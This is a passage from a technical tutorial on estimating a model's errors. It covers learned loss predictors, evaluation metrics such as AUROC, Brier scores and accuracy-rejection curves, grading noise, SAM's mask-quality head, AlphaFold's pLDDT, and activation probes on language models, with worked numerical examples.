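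The page calls the plain difference an "unsigned" error, although it keeps its sign. The difference is measurement minus prediction, so a user has to add the estimate to the base prediction to correct it. UNIQUE treats predicted errors as uncertainty values and benchmarks them alongside other methods. That makes sense for absolute and squared error, but a perfect estimator of the plain difference would output −0.5 for the acids and 0 for the salts, although the model is equally far off on both. *UNIQUE* (2024), the paper that introduced the library, reports that no uncertainty method is consistently robust on new samples, which is a good reason to benchmark an error model before relying on it.

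### Subtracting the noise

Someone deciding where to collect more data wants to know how much of the error a better model could remove. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, estimate this by subtraction. For squared error, the total splits as it did for the portable X-rays:

expected loss = noise variance + (prediction − true average)²

One way to estimate the avoidable part of a model's error is to train an estimator of its total error and subtract an estimate of the noise.

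One way to estimate the noise is to repeat measurements. Suppose a laboratory measures a compound three times and gets 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8. The sum of squared distances from the mean is 0.32, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of measurements, gives a noise variance of 0.16. If the error estimator predicts a squared error of 0.50 against a single measurement, the avoidable part is 0.34. If the labels are averages of three measurements, their noise variance is a third as large, and the chemist subtracts about 0.05 instead.

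When they have no noise estimate, Lahlou and colleagues subtract nothing and treat the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of the error not caused by noise. This is adequate for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere. If the noise varies, the noisiest inputs will rank too high.

The usual alternative is to train several networks and see where they disagree, but networks that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer. Lahlou and colleagues compared this approach with DEUP on predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. The disagreement between networks consistently understated the errors, while DEUP's estimates were of the right order of magnitude.

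### Training on one error measure to predict another

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether an assessor should train on the error measure that its user cares about. They used ten regression and ten classification datasets, all tabular. For each dataset, they trained 255 tree-based models, then trained assessors on the combined results, with each model's settings as extra inputs. For every pair of error measures, they compared an assessor trained on the measure of interest with one trained on the other measure, whose predictions they then converted to the measure of interest.

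One of the measures was a logistic error:

logistic error = 2 / (1 + 3^(−a/m)) − 1

Here a is the absolute error and m is its average over the dataset. The result is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for an average error, and it approaches 1 as the error grows.

Each comparison's score is a sum over datasets. A dataset adds +1 if training the assessor on the substitute measure ranked errors significantly better than training it directly on the target measure, −1 if it ranked them worse, and 0 for a tie. With boosted trees as the assessor, training on logistic error scored +3 out of 10 for predicting absolute error and +8 for predicting squared error. In classification, the logarithm of the probability given to the true class was the best measure to train on. It beat direct training on 8 of 10 datasets for predicting the quadratic score and on 9 of 10 for the spherical score, two other proper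 scoring rules for probability forecasts.

Outliers probably explain the regression result. When an error is ten times the usual size, its square is a hundred times the usual squared error. If the assessor is also trained with squared loss, missing that target can produce up to ten thousand times the loss of missing a typical one, so a few outliers can dominate the training. Logistic error limits their influence.

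Signed errors were poor substitutes for unsigned ones, scoring −9 or −10 in the worst cases. The salts above illustrate the problem, since their average signed error is 0 and no conversion can turn that into the correct absolute error of 0.5.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged the assessors only by rank correlation, so their result supports using a substitute error to sort inputs but doesn't show whether the converted predictions are the right size. Suppose an assessor can't distinguish inputs with absolute errors of 1 from equally common inputs with errors of 9. Trained on absolute error, it predicts 5, which becomes 25 when squared, but the average squared error is 41. Training it on logistic error and converting the prediction to squared error gives about 18 if the dataset's average error is 5. A developer who needs the actual size can correct the converted predictions by fitting a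 curve from them to real squared errors on held-out data. Some of the datasets were also small. The one on software costs has 145 projects, so after two 70/30 splits its assessors learned from about 30 distinct projects, each repeated 255 times.

### One answer or many

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possible prediction targets: the success rate over repeated samples, whether a "greedy" answer that uses the most likely next word at every step is correct, whether a majority vote over K samples is correct, and pass@K, which is whether any of K samples is correct.

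A model's error rate on the same question can differ widely depending on whether the developer scores a single sample, checks whether any of several samples is right, or takes a vote among them. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A vote among the five is right only 32% of the time if all the wrong samples give the same answer, but at least 66% of the time if they all give different ones. The developer should choose the target that matches how people will use the model.

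Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted these targets with probes on the model's internal activations, which a later section covers. They concluded that success under a fixed procedure is easier to predict than the success rate. Their evidence is weak because they scored the two predictions with different metrics, AUROC for the first and rank correlation for the second, and mostly on different problems.

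A developer who uses the success rate as the target has to estimate it from a few graded samples. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, used ten samples per input and trained on the fraction that were correct. At a true rate of 50%, this fraction has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out that this noise doesn't bias the training, since the fraction equals the true rate on average and the true rate still minimises the expected cross-entropy.

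The same argument applies with a single sample per question. If grading is the main expense, one answer to each of 5,000 questions will usually train a better estimator than five answers to each of 1,000, because the noise averages out across similar questions. Repeated samples make more sense when questions with known answers are scarce.

Converting a predicted success rate p into pass@K with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K can overestimate pass@K, because questions with the same prediction can have different success rates. If a model always solves half of a group of questions and never solves the rest, and nothing distinguishes the two halves in advance, the right prediction is 0.5 for each question. The formula then gives a pass@5 of 97%, but the true value is 50%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) assumes a spread of success rates around each prediction and averages the formula over it.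 It also separates wrong answers from those that hit a length limit, which is useful because a higher limit might correct an unfinished answer but won't change a finished one.

### Losses from data the model has not seen

A model can make far fewer errors on its training data than on new data. Corbière and colleagues' network classified 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 66.0% of its validation images. An estimator fitted to the training errors would predict an error rate of about 4% instead of 34%.

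The basic remedy, which Lahlou and colleagues present as an algorithm, is to fit the estimator to the base model's losses on held-out inputs. These inputs must also not be used to choose the base model's settings or to decide when to stop its training. Testing the estimator requires another labelled set.

Holding data out is expensive when labels are scarce. With 10,000 labelled examples, setting aside 20% leaves 8,000 for the base model and gives only 2,000 losses. Cross-fitting gets a loss from every example:

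1. Split the data into five equal parts.
2. Train a copy of the base model on four parts and record its loss on each example in the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.
4. Fit the estimator to all 10,000 losses.
5. Train the final base model on all 10,000 examples.

This takes six training runs instead of one. The losses also come from the copies, not the final model. Each copy trained on only 8,000 examples, so its errors tend to be slightly larger than the final model's, and some of its mistakes will be unique to it. A small fresh sample is enough to check whether the estimates are too high on average. Lahlou and colleagues used a variant with repeated random splits. In one image experiment, they left out whole classes at a time so that their estimator would also learn from errors on unfamiliar kinds of image.

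Someone who can't retrain a downloaded model can't use cross-fitting and needs newly labelled inputs instead. UNIQUE's error models learn from both the training and the calibration rows, so a user who supplies ordinary predictions for the training rows will include errors that are too small. Supplying cross-fitted predictions for those rows would avoid this.

Held-out data don't always give better results. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images and compared this with using a validation set of 10% of the samples. With a simple network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the score was 57.3% with the training images and 33.4% with the validation set. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost equal, at 73.7% and 73.9%. The digit classifier was over 97% accurate, so its small validation set contained few errors. The score also depends only on ranking,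 so an estimator can score well even if it predicts far too few errors. Estimates of the right size still require losses from unseen data.

Training and test data aren't truly separate if near-duplicates appear in both. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems into nine languages and kept all ten versions of each problem in the same split. If the versions had been in different splits, an estimator could have done well on a Turkish problem just because it had learned how the model did on the English one.

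### Mistakes in the grading

Suppose a base model is 98% accurate and a developer has 5,000 labelled inputs. The model makes about 100 errors on them. If the grader catches 95% of the errors and wrongly fails 1% of the correct answers, it reports 95 real errors and 49 false ones. A third of the estimator's examples of error are therefore correct answers, although the grader is right almost 99% of the time. A person can recheck all 144 reported errors in an afternoon, but finding the five missed errors among the other 4,856 inputs would take far longer.

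Automated graders of free text are often much worse than this. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated grader of unsafe responses with one of the paper's authors on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 80%. The paper's figures imply that the grader failed 17 of the 104 responses that the human passed and passed 23 of the 96 that the human failed. The checked responses can't have been typical, since the grader failed at most 7.5% of all responses in the two main runs. A developer should still run a check like this before trusting an estimator built on such labels.

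Purely random grading mistakes do limited damage. If a grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random, a group with a true error rate of 2% appears to have 11.6%, and a group at 50% stays at 50%. The first estimate is too high, but the groups are still in the right order. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that a language model used as a grader can change its verdict when asked again, and averages several such graders to get its reference.

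Systematic mistakes are more harmful because an estimator can learn them. ROUGE-L, which grades an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, tends to favour short answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that answer length did well as an uncertainty estimate when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. The language-model grader agreed better with humans. An estimator trained on word-overlap grades would partly be predicting length, a shortcut of the kind a later section discusses.

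### When errors are rare

Even with perfect grading, 100 errors in 5,000 inputs are few to learn from. They are enough to estimate the overall error rate fairly well, at 2% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, but an error estimator has to find differences between groups of inputs. A group of 250 inputs with a true error rate of 2% will have five errors on average, and anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. A group of the same size with twice the error rate will have ten on average, and often as few as six. A developer needs about 1,100 inputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

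Testing also uses up errors. If the developer keeps a fifth of the data for testing, the test set contains about 20 errors. A measured AUROC of 0.80 then has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.92.

The rarity of errors also means that most alarms are false. Suppose an estimator flags 250 of the 5,000 inputs, including 50 of the 100 that the model gets wrong. The model is wrong on 20% of the flagged inputs, ten times its average rate, but the other 200 flags are false alarms.

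A developer can miss a language model's rare failures even on inputs they have tested. A prompt that produces a bad answer 1% of the time will show no failure in five samples 95% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five samples each and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

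They then trained an estimator on the five-sample results and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had shown no failure. In the top tenth of the ranking, 41% of the prompts produced at least one failure in the 150 samples, compared with 16% of all 4,923. A rough first estimator can therefore help a developer find more examples of the error, which can be used to train a better estimator.

Errors are overrepresented in a sample collected this way, so the developer has to correct for that with weights. Suppose the lender has 50,000 past applications it could grade, and a rough estimator marks 5,000 of them as suspicious. The model is wrong on 10% of the suspicious ones and 1.1% of the rest, or 2% overall. Grading 5,000 at random yields about 100 errors, while grading 2,500 from each group yields about 278. But 278 errors in 5,000 is a rate of 5.6%, so an estimator fitted to this sample without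 weights would overstate the risk. Each suspicious application in the sample represents 2 in the full set, and each of the others represents 18. Training with those weights brings the average predicted error rate back to 2%.

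## Measuring whether an error estimator works

An error estimator can rank inputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. It ranks well if it gives riskier inputs higher estimates, which is enough for a hospital that wants doctors to check the riskiest tenth of its X-rays. A bank that weighs the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of a manual check also needs calibration, meaning estimates that match the real error rates.

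Suppose an estimator sorts ten cases from safest to riskiest, and the base model's answers, in that order, are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The estimator ranks the right answer as safer in 4 of the pairs with the first error, 6 with the second and 7 with the third, so its AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

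Here are three estimators that could be scored on these cases:

| Estimated chance of error, in order | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, … 10% | 0.81 | 0.258 |
| 30% for every case | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 6%, 12%, 18%, … 60% | 0.81 | 0.163 |

The first estimator ranks inputs well, but its estimates average 5.5% when the real error rate is 30%. Someone who refuses every input with an estimated risk above 20% would refuse nothing. The second has the right average but can't help anyone choose between cases. The third multiplies the first's estimates by six, which greatly improves the Brier score without changing the order or the AUROC. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, AUROC doesn't distinguish the first from the third, so a developer should also report a measure of calibration.

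### Accepting only the safest cases

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the base model's accuracy on the inputs a user accepts against the share the user refuses, starting with the riskiest. For the ten cases, it passes through these points:

| Cases accepted | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 83% | 86% | 75% | 78% | 70% |

Users often have a fixed error tolerance, so a practical summary is the largest share of inputs they can accept without exceeding it. With a tolerance of 15%, they can accept seven of the ten cases, since one error in seven is 14.3%. With a tolerance of 10%, they can accept only four. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported this share at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and found that the best pairing of language model and estimator depended on the tolerance. The error rate can also fall as users accept more cases. Accepting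 five or six would exceed the 15% limit, but accepting seven would not. A threshold chosen on a small sample may therefore fail on new inputs. A later section covers thresholds with guarantees.

The area under the curve averages the accuracy over all acceptance levels. It is 0.87 here, compared with 0.70 for a random order and 0.94 for a perfect one. Many papers plot the error rate instead, which would give an area of 0.13 here. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the error-rate curve as the expected error rate for a user who randomly picks what share of inputs to accept.

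*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) argues that this area depends too much on errors near the top of the ranking. Suppose one estimator ranks an error first, then the seven right answers, then the other two errors. Its AUROC is 0.67 and its area is 0.68. Another ranks four right answers first, then all three errors, then the other three right answers. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.57, but its area is larger, at 0.80. The first estimator has the smaller area because the error it ranks first lowers the accuracy at every acceptance level.

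Traub and colleagues' alternative divides the accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve is:

area = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Lower scores are better. The original ten cases score 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085, while the two orders just described score 0.115 and 0.135, which reverses their ranking. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching to this measure changed the top three on five of them. They also found that some of the most confident errors on CIFAR-10 were ambiguous or mislabelled images, so a few bad labels can distort the older area. But a user who accepts only the four safest cases gets one error from the first order and none from the second, so the second is better for that user despite its worse score. The new measure is therefore better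 for comparing methods in general than for choosing one for a very cautious user.

### What an estimator has to beat

The easiest baseline is a constant prediction equal to the average loss on the estimator's training examples. If a base model is wrong 2% of the time, always predicting 2% gives a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks excellent even though the prediction can't distinguish inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right. The first estimator in the table above is worse than a constant, despite its good ranking.

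A second baseline is the self-estimate after recalibration. Suppose a model states 99% confidence on every input and is right on 80% of them. An estimator that always outputs a 20% chance of error has an advantage of 0.19² = 0.0361 over the self-estimate, although it has learned nothing about individual inputs. To exclude advantages like this one, a developer can fit a curve from the self-estimate to the observed loss, using the same held-out examples that trained the estimator, and measure the estimator's advantage over that curve.

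Input length is a baseline for error estimators on text. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) predicted how hard 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks were for AI agents, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within benchmarks. On benchmarks included in the training data, length alone scored 0.086 and an embedding of a language model's reasoning about the task scored 0.107. On new benchmarks, length scored 0.101 and the embedding scored 0.017. A larger set of features did clearly better, scoring 0.399 on familiar benchmarks and 0.225 on new ones.

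If the estimator also receives the base model's answer, the answer's length should be one of the baselines. A language model's probability for a whole answer is a product of word probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that this distorts the AUROC if the grader also favours short answers, as ROUGE-L does. One check is to predict error from length alone, then measure how much adding the estimate improves the fit. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), after controlling for prompt length, language models' ratings of the effort a task required raised R², a measure of fit, by 0.097, while their stated confidence raised it by 0.061.

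The last baseline is topic, meaning the average loss for the input's subject, dataset or other obvious group. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for how much of an AUROC comes from differences between groups:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both cases belong to the same group. In the hospital example, both cases come from the same scanner in 43% of the pairs. The look-up table gives those two cases the same estimate, so it scores 0.5 on these pairs. It scores 0.89 on the rest, so its pooled AUROC is 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.89 = 0.72. That ranking helps a hospital with both scanners but is no use to one with only the portable machine. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline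 result.

Differences between groups can account for nearly all of an apparently good result. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained predictors to read the record of an AI agent's unfinished attempt at a software problem and estimate whether it would fail. Their two main predictors had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63, not significantly better than the 0.61 of a baseline that used only the record's length and the agent's overall failure rate. A score based on how many other models had failed on the same problem reached 0.92 without using the attempt at all. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a similar difficulty score had an AUROC of 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same task.

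Neither difficulty score is available for a new problem, because both depend on earlier attempts at it. An estimator that only identifies hard problems is still useful for choosing which problems to give to a person, but not for deciding whether to stop one attempt and start another. When a test pools several base models, the baseline should also include each model's average loss. Krsteski and Meyer assigned every task the same difficulty and still got an AUROC of 0.715, only because some agents were more capable than others.

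### Comparing estimators for different base models

If a base model always fails, an estimator that always predicts a 100% chance of error gets a perfect Brier score of 0, even though no one should use the model on any input. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use the accuracy-rejection curve to rank a language model and its estimator as a pair. At any error tolerance below 100%, a user can accept none of this model's answers.

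Even when the differences in accuracy are less extreme, Brier scores for different base models aren't directly comparable. Winkler's score, published in 1994, rescales them to correct for this. Write c for the base model's accuracy and a for the estimated chance that an answer is right. Each case then scores:

(squared error of c − squared error of a) / D

where D is (1 − c)² if a is greater than c, and c² otherwise. The average over all cases is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant equal to c, and negative for anything worse than the constant. The three estimators in the first table score −0.53, 0 and 0.33.

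The rescaled score can be very noisy when errors are rare. Suppose a model is 98% accurate and the estimator gives each answer a 99% chance of being right. Each right answer then adds 0.75 to the total, and each wrong one subtracts 49.25. One error cancels about 66 right answers, so the score needs a large test set.

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve has the opposite problem, because it rises with the base model's accuracy even if the estimator is useless. A random order gives a 90% accurate model an area of about 0.90, which is higher than the 0.87 in the ten-case example. Subtracting the area from that of a perfect order, as some researchers do, only partly removes this effect. On a large test set, a random order falls short of a perfect one by −a × ln(a), where a is now the base model's accuracy. That is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A random order has an AUROC of 0.5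 in both cases, so AUROC is easier to compare across models, but it doesn't show whether either model is accurate enough to use.

### The gap to a perfect order

A perfect order puts every right answer before every wrong one. Accuracy on the accepted answers is then 100% until the user has accepted all the right ones, and after that it is the base model's accuracy divided by the share of answers accepted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* studies the gap between this ideal and the actual accuracy. For the ten cases, the gap is 14 percentage points when the user accepts seven and zero when the user accepts four.

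Part of the gap may be impossible to close with the information available. Suppose the hospital accepts 800 of its 1,000 X-rays. The model is right on 900, so a perfect order would give 100% accuracy. The self-estimate is the same for every X-ray, so ordering by it amounts to choosing 800 at random, which gives 90% on average. The best order based on the scanner accepts the 800 from the fixed machine and gives 95%. Of the 10 points between the self-estimate and the perfect order, 5 are ranking error, and no order based on the scanner could remove the other 5.

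Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise is how often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error is how much worse the base model is than that classifier.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
- Statistical error comes from testing on a finite sample, and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.
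- The remainder comes mainly from imperfect training and distribution shift.

They prove that the gap is at most the sum of the five sources, but the sources overlap, so they are not shares of the gap. For the 800 random X-rays, noise (10 points) and ranking error (5 points) already add up to more than the gap of 10. The paper's formula for approximation error also doesn't match its description, because it gives zero whenever the model predicts class 1, even if that prediction is bad. The list is more useful for deciding what to fix than for calculating exactly how much each source contributes to the gap.

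Rabanser and Papernot tested the sources one at a time. The gap was larger for a small image network than for two bigger ones, and larger on images whose human labellers disagreed more. It also grew when they corrupted the test images or took them from a different hospital.

On the question set MMLU, the area of the gap was 0.107 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 language models and 0.082 for the larger. But the larger model was also more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%), which by itself shrinks the gap. The smaller model's gap was 35% of the gap that a random order would leave, and the larger model's was 37%. On a second question set, ARC-Challenge, the share was 35% for both. The larger model's confidence was therefore no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

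Recalibration can't reduce ranking error if it keeps the inputs in the same order, because the safest 40%, for example, are still the same inputs with the same errors. This is why multiplying the estimates by six in the ten-case example didn't change the accuracy-rejection curve. Recalibration by binning can make the order worse, because it gives many inputs the same estimate.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, the model's confidence is 0.576 on one input and 0.512 on another. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428. Such swaps made little difference in their image experiments, where temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it reordered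 the inputs.

For right-or-wrong loss, a limit on the estimators' advantage also limits the self-estimate's ranking error. If no estimator with the available inputs has an advantage above A, and the user accepts a share c of the inputs, the ranking error is at most √(2A/c) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rabanser and Papernot omit the c, which makes their bound too strong when the user accepts only a few inputs. For the X-rays, A is 0.01, so the bound is 16 points when the user accepts 80% of the inputs. The true ranking error is 5 points.

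They also treat a large advantage as proof of poor ranking, but the model that always states 99% confidence is a counterexample. If its chance of being right is 80% on every input, an estimator that reports 80% has an advantage of 0.0361, even though no ordering of the inputs is better than any other. Measuring the advantage over the recalibrated self-estimate removes this false signal.

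## Building an estimator from the model's own internal features

Developers predict a network's errors from its internal features in two ways. Some add an error-predicting head and train it together with the rest of the network. Others fit a probe to the activations of the finished network, which they leave unchanged. Training a head requires control over the network's training, while fitting a probe requires only a copy of the network and some inputs with known answers.

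### A head that learns alongside the network

The loss-prediction module of Yoo and Kweon is a head. In their image classifier, it takes activations from four points in the network. At each point it averages every feature over the whole image, and a small layer turns the averages into 128 numbers. A final layer combines the resulting 512 numbers into one predicted loss. The training loss adds the module's own loss to that of the main task:

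total loss = task loss + λ × module loss

The obvious module loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual task loss. Yoo and Kweon tried it and got a poor module. They explain that task losses shrink as the network learns, so the module mostly follows this shrinking instead of learning which images are harder. They replaced it with a loss on pairs of images:

module loss = max(0, 1 − s × (a − b))

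Here a and b are the predicted losses for the two images, and s is +1 if the first image has the larger actual loss and −1 otherwise. Suppose the actual losses are 2.0 and 0.5. The penalty is zero for predictions of 3.0 and 1.5, because they are in the right order and at least 1 apart. It is 0.7 for predictions of 0.4 and 0.1, and 1.3 for predictions of 0.1 and 0.4. These penalties would be the same if the actual losses were 0.02 and 0.005, so the shrinking no longer matters.

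The module's output is only a ranking score. Adding 100 to every prediction would leave the penalties unchanged, so a developer who needs the size of the error has to use held-out data to fit a curve from scores to losses. The module also learns from the network's own training images, and the images hardest in training may differ from those hardest in use.

On test images, the module ordered about 91% of pairs correctly by loss for image classification, 75% for locating body parts and 70% for object detection, where guessing would get 50%. Yoo and Kweon also compared it with entropy, a measure of how spread out the network's output probabilities are, for choosing images to label. Final performance was higher with the module by 0.4 percentage points for classification, 1.2 for detection and 1.5 for body parts. A classifier's probabilities are a reasonable guide to its errors. The body-part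 network outputs heatmaps instead, and entropy computed from them had a correlation of only 0.45 with the actual loss, compared with 0.68 for the module.

### Segment Anything's mask-quality score

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in images. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the object. The usual measure of a mask's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the true object divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

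A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM outputs three masks for a single click. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) added a small head that estimates each mask's IoU, which is used to rank the masks. They trained the head with a squared-error loss, which they added to the mask loss. Squared error may have worked better here than for Yoo and Kweon because IoU is always between 0 and 1. Training also went through the 11 million images only about twice, so errors on training images were probably close to errors on new ones.

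The head helped produce SA-1B, a public dataset of 1.1 billion masks that SAM drew automatically. Mintun and colleagues discarded masks with an estimated IoU below 0.88 and masks that changed noticeably when the cut-off for including a pixel moved. Professional annotators then corrected all the masks in 500 images, and 94% of the masks had an IoU above 0.9 with their corrected versions. This isn't a clean test of the head, because the annotators started from SAM's masks and the head was not the only filter.

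The head is less reliable at choosing among the three masks. Given one click per object, SAM's top-rated mask beat an earlier model, RITM, on 16 of 23 datasets, while the best of the three masks, chosen by comparing them with the true object, beat RITM on all 23. Mintun and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, because a click doesn't show whether the annotator outlined the shirt or the person. That part of the error can't be reduced using the click alone. *SAMRefiner* (2025), which uses SAM to clean up rough masks, found a similar gap and attributes it to the head's lack of training on the objects in question. *SAMRefiner* adds a few trainable weights to the head and trains it to give the highest score to the mask closest to the rough one.

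*UOIS-SAM* (2024) combines SAM's built-in IoU head with a probe. It keeps SAM frozen and trains a small network on 512 internal features per mask to predict a correction, which it adds to the head's IoU estimate.

Meta changed the head's training in *SAM 2* (2024), which also handles video. It uses absolute error instead of squared error, restricts the output to between 0 and 1, and trains the estimates for all three masks so that the head learns more about bad ones. With absolute error, the score estimates the median IoU instead of the average. If a mask for an ambiguous click has an IoU of 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, the median is 0.9 but the average is only 0.62. A user who needs the average IoU should therefore recalibrate the score.

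SAM 2 also has a separate score for whether the object is visible in a video frame, as *MoSAM* (2025) describes. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) finds objects from short phrases such as "yellow school bus". Its "presence head" separates recognising an object from locating it, which improved detection accuracy.

### AlphaFold's confidence in each residue

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. It also estimates its own error by giving each residue a score from 0 to 100, called the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT).

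pLDDT is AlphaFold's estimate of lDDT, a score that measures how well a prediction preserves the distances between nearby atoms. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains the calculation. Of the pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, lDDT counts the share whose distance in the prediction is correct to within a tolerance, averaged over several tolerances, typically 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. During training, a small network learns to predict each residue's lDDT from the 384 numbers that AlphaFold has computed for that residue.

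Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, tested the estimate on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.76. The best-fitting line was almost the ideal one:

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The estimates were close to the right size, but a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation between chains unexplained. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.73 for single residues. The paper treats a pLDDT above 70 as a sign that the protein's backbone is generally right, and one above 90 as a sign that the side chains usually point the right way too. In the human proteome,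 58% of residues scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

A low pLDDT can mean that AlphaFold failed, or that the region of the protein has no fixed shape to predict. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low pLDDT detected these disordered regions well, with an AUROC of 0.897. A head trained to predict which residues an experiment would resolve did slightly better, at 0.921.

*Fold or flop* stresses that even a high pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. Two parts of a protein can each have the right shape but be in the wrong position relative to each other. AlphaFold therefore has another head that predicts errors between pairs of residues, and it uses these predictions to estimate the whole structure's accuracy. Jumper and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between this estimate and the true value.

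### Fitting a probe to a frozen model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. They also prompted models to judge whether their own answers were correct, but Lugoloobi and colleagues note that this requires generating extra text. Much of the later work leaves the language model unchanged and fits a probe to its activations.

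A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on all the tokens before it, so the end of the prompt, where they can depend on the whole question, is a natural place for a probe. Chat models also add a few fixed tokens after the question to mark the start of the reply, and a probe may work best at any one of these.

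The recipe of Lugoloobi and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the frozen model on questions with known answers, save its activations at the end of each prompt and grade its answers.
2. For each layer and each of the last few token positions, fit a regression from the activations to the grades.
3. Repeat this with several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the regression's weights small.
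4. Choose the layer, position and strength that work best on questions left out of the fitting.
5. Recalibrate the chosen probe and test it once on new questions.

For right-or-wrong grades, the probe is a logistic regression:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w·h is the sum of their products. Fitting minimises the average cross-entropy plus α times the sum of the squared weights, where α is the regularisation strength. The penalty matters because h often has thousands of entries, and an unpenalised linear probe with more features than training examples can usually fit any set of grades perfectly, even random ones. One of Lugoloobi and colleagues' training sets, for example, has only 640 problems.

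Step 4 can use cross-validation, which rotates the left-out part as cross-fitting does, but the chosen probe's score is still too optimistic. A developer who tries 28 layers, five token positions and eight strengths compares 1,120 probes, and the highest score is partly due to luck. For the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.891 on the questions used to choose it and 0.846 on the test questions.

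Probes work on other kinds of network too. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) built error estimators for a fixed object detector, some that used its internal features and some that didn't. Adding the features improved the ranking of errors in 15 of 16 test conditions but improved the Brier score in only 4. The features helped find badly placed boxes, duplicates and detections of empty background in every condition, but helped find wrong class labels in only 2.

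### Predicting success before a language model answers

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their recipe on mathematics and programming problems. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and two American contests, the AMC and the harder AIME. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. They used small Qwen2.5 models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

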